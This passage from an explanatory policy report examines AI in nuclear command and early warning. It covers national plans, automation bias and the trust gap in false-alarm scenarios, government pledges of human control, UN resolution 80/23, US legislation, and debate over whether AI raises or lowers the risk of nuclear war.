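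Official plans are even vaguer. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Much of the American system is too old to run current AI, so AI's role will depend on choices made during modernisation. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, September 2026), by Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American policy group, described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to their conventional and nuclear command systems, but did not identify any particular system.

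| Country | What officials or published documents establish | What analysts infer or suspect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | STRATCOM plans to use AI to speed up decisions | Rule-based programs already merge warning data; machine learning is probably under study |
| Russia | Officials said in 2011 and 2018 that the partly automated Perimeter system still worked; President Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater drone in 2018 | The military is adding AI to nuclear command |
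| China | Military researchers publish work on merging sensor data | The military is adding AI to nuclear command, partly from fear for the survival of its forces |
| Britain and France | Both promise human control; Britain's promise allows for AI in its "strategic systems" | Little specific |
| India | Officials say humans would decide on nuclear use; the military has a framework for trustworthy AI | Little specific |
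| Israel, North Korea and Pakistan | Almost nothing | North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted by automation because their forces are vulnerable |

The evidence on Russia mostly concerns automation that predates modern AI. According to Depp and Scharre's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), the Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If its sensors indicated a nuclear attack while it was active, the system would wait a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none came, it would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

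A government could also keep AI out of its nuclear command system and still base a nuclear decision on AI's output. Shanahan points to ordinary military tools, such as software that finds objects in satellite images and language models that help staff analyse a mission. Their results could pass into an intelligence assessment, then into a briefing, without anyone mentioning that AI produced them. Leaders who do not know they are relying on AI cannot adjust their trust in it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

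### Detecting launches

For several minutes after software reports a launch, a watch officer can check the report only against the satellite's data. A crew that relies too heavily on the software could pass on a false alarm with high confidence, and one that distrusts it could dismiss a real attack. Horowitz warns that a military that trusted its software completely might employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the process, leaving nobody to judge a warning as Petrov did.

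The main safety argument for AI here is that it could save time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that software able to recognise patterns faster than people could give leaders longer to decide. In Blair's timeline, the satellite detects the plume after one minute and the watch team gives its first verdict after four, so faster analysis could save at most about three minutes at that stage. If every later step came three minutes earlier and the launch deadline did not change, the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven, although the radars would still report when they do now.

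Horowitz worries that a trust gap could waste those extra minutes and leave a false alarm undetected, but also thinks slight distrust could protect against automation bias. These points are compatible because the software can report either an attack or a false alarm.

In the earlier example, a lone satellite alarm on a crisis day is 91% likely to be real. A cautious officer might give the alarm half the weight that its test record supports, in case software trained on simulated attacks makes more mistakes in practice. That would lower the officer's estimate to 83%. If an independent radar then confirmed the attack, the estimate would rise to 99.98%, so the initial caution would barely affect the final judgment. It would matter more if the enemy had blinded the radar, or if the officer had to act before the radar could report.

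Suppose a second program examines the alarm and classifies it as sunlight on cloud. If the program is ten times as likely to give this classification to a false alarm as to a real attack, the probability of an attack should fall from 91% to 50%. An officer who gives the report only half the proper weight will still put the probability at 67%. Slight distrust is therefore a safeguard when the machine reports an attack but dangerous when it reports that there is none, and a general dislike of the software would produce both effects.

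### Merging sensor data

The specialists at the federation's workshop considered early warning a lower-stakes use of AI, like maintenance, at least when rule-based programs merge several streams of data. They saw less risk where an application has clear measures of success, real data and human oversight. Merging routine sensor readings has some of these advantages. But it is not low-stakes, since the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from simple equipment that was only supposed to store or carry data.

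An officer who sees the satellite and radar reports separately can tell within seconds whether both have detected a missile. If the system shows only a combined assessment, an officer who over-relies on it could mistake one sensor's error for an attack confirmed by both.

Distrust is also a risk here. A stealthy cruise missile might leave only faint traces on several sensors, none of them convincing alone. Officers who ignored the combined picture and checked each sensor by hand could miss it.

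Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should supplement dual phenomenology with a "dual algorithm" rule, under which two AI systems trained on different data would have to agree. Higgins (2025) makes a similar suggestion in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*. Such a rule could catch an error that only one system makes. It would give less protection against misleading sensor data, because two systems using the same satellite could both mistake the same cloud for a missile.

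### Forecasting an adversary's intentions

Forecasts are much harder to check than observations. An analyst can often confirm that a truck is beside a missile, but has no sensor for what an enemy leader plans to do. Depp and Scharre illustrate the difference with an algorithm that recognises signs of a missile being fuelled. If the algorithm labels these signs "fueling", an analyst might look for more information. The label "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion about intent, even though the same image might equally show an exercise.

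The workshop participants considered predicting an adversary's behaviour to be among the riskier uses of AI. Messmer warns that a model trained on other crises could misread a nuclear one. An enemy might also try to mislead the model. Shanahan warns of deepfake audio or video statements attributed to leaders, and of disinformation designed to alter the indicators that analysts watch.

Over-reliance on a forecast could cause harm later, when a sensor gives a false alarm. A mistaken forecast could inflate the base rate and make a lone satellite alarm seem probably real, without anyone in the warning centre knowing that AI had produced the forecast. Under a rule like the one Blair attributed to NORAD, which counted strategic intelligence as equal to a sensor, the forecast could supply half of the case for a high-confidence report.

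A government that distrusted a correct forecast of war would lose time it could have used to prevent the war. Days before an attack, leaders can telephone their counterparts, ask for better intelligence or call off an exercise that looks threatening. These steps do little harm if the forecast is wrong, so even a doubtful forecast may justify them. Only a far more reliable forecast would justify moving nuclear forces, because that could alarm the other side.

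Shanahan judged in 2025 that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models' forecasting has improved since then, as the Metaculus contest showed, but an official cannot tell from a better average score whether a particular forecast of an attack is right.

### Proposing options

Software could help write war plans years in advance or suggest responses during a crisis. Peacetime planners can spend months checking an option's assumptions about geography, available forces and likely casualties. A president on Blair's timeline has about seven minutes. In that time an adviser might confirm that the forces are available, but nobody could properly examine the model behind the casualty estimates or work out which alternatives the software had left out.

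The workshop participants worried less about AI output that people can check without time pressure. This favours using AI for planning over using it for advice in a crisis, although they classed planning as risky too. Planning produces the options that a president later sees, so an error that planners miss could remain in those options for years.

A leader who relied too much on such a menu might choose the best item without noticing that the menu left out the option to wait. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated lists that neglect creative solutions. Written war plans can narrow choices in the same way without AI, but software also makes the list look complete, especially if it is presented as having compared thousands of alternatives.

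Distrust could be just as harmful if the software's advice was to wait. A leader who rejected it because it came from a machine would be left with the options staff had prepared, which might all involve using nuclear weapons. Either error would be hard to recognise even afterwards, because nobody could observe the outcome of the rejected option.

### What governments have promised

Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, contains the broadest of these promises. The main UN text is General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which quotes the statement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024. Ballawar (2026) reports India's position in *Human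 Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*. The British wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Commitment | Key words | What it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the US, July 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | The launch decision and part of the information behind it | Political promise, repeated in October 2025 |
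| Britain's defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control of the weapons | National policy |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | A provision on automation bias | Military AI in general, with no mention of nuclear weapons | Non-binding; about 60 states |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The launch decision only | Non-binding, with no agreed definitions |
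| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Weapons, the checking of orders, and their execution | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" | The whole nuclear command system | Adopted, but non-binding |
| India, February 2026 | The decision "would be taken by humans" | The launch decision only | National statement |

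The Biden–Xi statement would rule out a machine that launched missiles by itself, but it would not prevent automation bias. In Tao's simulated crisis, a human made every decision to launch, even when that person had accepted the AI's false warning. Even Perimeter might satisfy the statement's wording, because on Depp and Scharre's account a duty officer would still have to act. Britain's phrase "human political control" is stricter on this point, since a junior officer is not a political leader.

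The promise by France, Britain and the United States goes further because it includes the word "informing". The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 uses the same word in promising a human in the loop. Depp and Scharre ask which actions are critical to informing a president. A general could satisfy a narrow reading of the policy by reading out an algorithm's recommendation, while a broader reading would require people to understand the underlying data and form their own judgment before anything reached the president. The broader reading would protect far better against a false warning, but people might not be able to follow it in the three minutes before the first verdict.

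SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have not yet defined which actions must remain under human oversight. The Federation of American Scientists knew of no American guidance or measures for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. An engineer designing a warning display therefore cannot tell from existing policy whether it must show the raw sensor data.

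The US-initiated Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a provision on automation bias, which calls for training people who use military AI to understand its limits and avoid over-reliance. According to Shanahan, a draft of the declaration also included a promise of human control over the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. The promises about nuclear weapons made by the three Western states and by Biden and Xi do not mention automation bias.

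Resolution 80/23 covers both subjects, but it refers to "cognitive and automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design". This describes a defect in the software, and a warning officer can over-rely on software that has no such defect. None of these nuclear texts addresses the trust gap, so a government could comply with all of them and still have crews who ignore a good system.

### Votes and laws since 2024

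General statements in favor of human control have drawn broad support. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed human control at a conference on military AI in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. Agreement weakened when the UN General Assembly considered nuclear command systems as a whole.

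The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and India abstained. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) concludes that no nuclear weapon state supported the resolution.

States could oppose the resolution and still support human control. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their 2022 promise. Ballawar interprets India's abstention as a demand for rules negotiated by consensus. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI. It had supported a similar one a year earlier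 but now feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear states to publish policies showing how they will keep their command systems under human control, and it put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026. Before that session, the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closed without an agreed document, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records. InDepthNews reports that negotiators had dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command that only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. AI did not cause the breakdown, which Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes largely to wording about Iran.

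American law on AI in nuclear systems deals mainly with what happens after a president decides. Under Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, which the section lists as covering the weapons, the validation of orders and the human actions that carry them out. A false warning that persuaded a president to give a valid order would compromise none of these. A House bill from April 2023 also dealt with the launch, and would have barred spending on any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control".

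Later measures are less specific to nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the defence bill for 2026 would have a Pentagon committee assess how advanced AI affects commanders' oversight and people's ability to override it. The bill became law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists AI among its main cyber-related subjects. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (US Senate, 2026), a bill on secure and accountable use of AI by the Pentagon. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

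Depp and Scharre recall that in the 1980s, while the United States was developing missile defences, Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before strategic defences could engage. They recommend a similar law for nuclear use, partly because a later administration could not simply reverse it.

Other countries would still have trouble checking whether anyone kept such a promise. Horowitz points out that a system's degree of autonomy is not directly observable. Kimball proposes regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. But governments that keep their warning procedures secret are unlikely to welcome auditors, and a detailed report could help an enemy deceive the system.

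### Would AI raise or lower the risk of nuclear war?

Specialists disagree about AI's overall effect, and many see both dangers and benefits, depending on the use. Shanahan and Kimball emphasise the dangers. Depp and Scharre think AI could reduce nuclear risk through better warning and more resilient forces if governments use it properly, but they fear that automation will gradually expand without clear rules. Herbert Lin's 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, which Horowitz cites, proposes in its subtitle a "commonsense approach" to the costs and benefits. Horowitz sets out both sides and concludes that the evidence does not yet show which is right.

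One reason for optimism is that militaries want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of them. Horowitz argues that predictions of disaster often assume that states will ignore these interests. In line with this argument, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 when it carried nuclear weapons, although the aircraft could eventually fly some missions without one. Depp and Scharre note that this was his preference, not official policy.

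Such caution can fade, as it did when the US Army made Patriot's once-forbidden automatic mode the default. It is also strongest for the most obviously dangerous uses. A service that would never let software launch a missile may readily buy a program that summarises intelligence, and such programs are part of Shanahan's indirect route to a nuclear decision.

Horowitz expects states to be more cautious about AI when they are confident that their forces could survive an attack and retaliate, because they have less reason to risk relying on it. Vulnerable states may accept unreliable automation because it is fast. American reluctance fits this prediction. Russia has been more willing to automate, but it is a less clear case because Horowitz attributes this to a different cause, its weakness in conventional forces. North Korea and Pakistan would be better tests, but almost nothing about their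 systems is public.

The type of government may also matter. Autocrats' dislike of delegating power should make them wary of autonomous weapons, but Horowitz suggests that they may distrust their own officers even more and see algorithms as a way to bypass people who might disobey. An officer who hesitates over an alarm, as Petrov did, is a safeguard against false warnings, but a ruler worried about loyalty may see that officer as a fault in the system.

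Not everyone agrees that AI will give leaders more time. Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to compress the time for judgment, and some workshop participants feared that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions. Both views may be right, but about different situations. Once missiles are in the air, their flight time limits how long people have to decide, and faster detection leaves them more of that time. Before any launch, the pace depends on what both governments do, so one that decides faster may force its opponent to do the same. The federation also points out other ways to create decision time. A government that gave up launching on warning would gain far more than the three minutes that software might save on Blair's timeline.

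AI could also affect warning crews in a country that kept it out of its own nuclear systems. If an enemy's AI could track its mobile missiles and submarines, the government might fear losing them in a surprise attack. Suppose the government first thought that a mistaken launch would be 99 times as bad as holding back during a real attack. By the earlier formula, it should launch only if an attack is more than 99% likely. If it came to believe that few of its weapons would survive, holding back might seem 11 times as bad as before, and the threshold would fall to 90%. A single satellite alarm that was 91% likely to be real would then be enough to justify a launch.

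Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work well soon. An attacker would have to find every mobile launcher at once, pass on the locations and strike before the launchers moved. Tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors and better batteries, communications and AI. These are good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would succeed, but they are less reassuring about the threshold, which depends on what a government fears. Some of the federation's specialists thought that China was enlarging its arsenal partly because it worried about the survival of its forces, and that China and the United States each assumed the other was pursuing nuclear uses of AI.

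Faster progress in AI could raise or lower the risk from unreliable systems. Horowitz argues that slow progress would keep such systems out of service, while fast progress might fix their problems sooner. Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress further.

For many tasks, a better model would soon have a track record that justified more trust. Maintenance crews, for instance, can see whether the parts it flags do fail. There is no such record for detecting a mass attack or predicting a first strike, however capable the model becomes. Officers who had watched the same model succeed at everything else might still trust it with these tasks.
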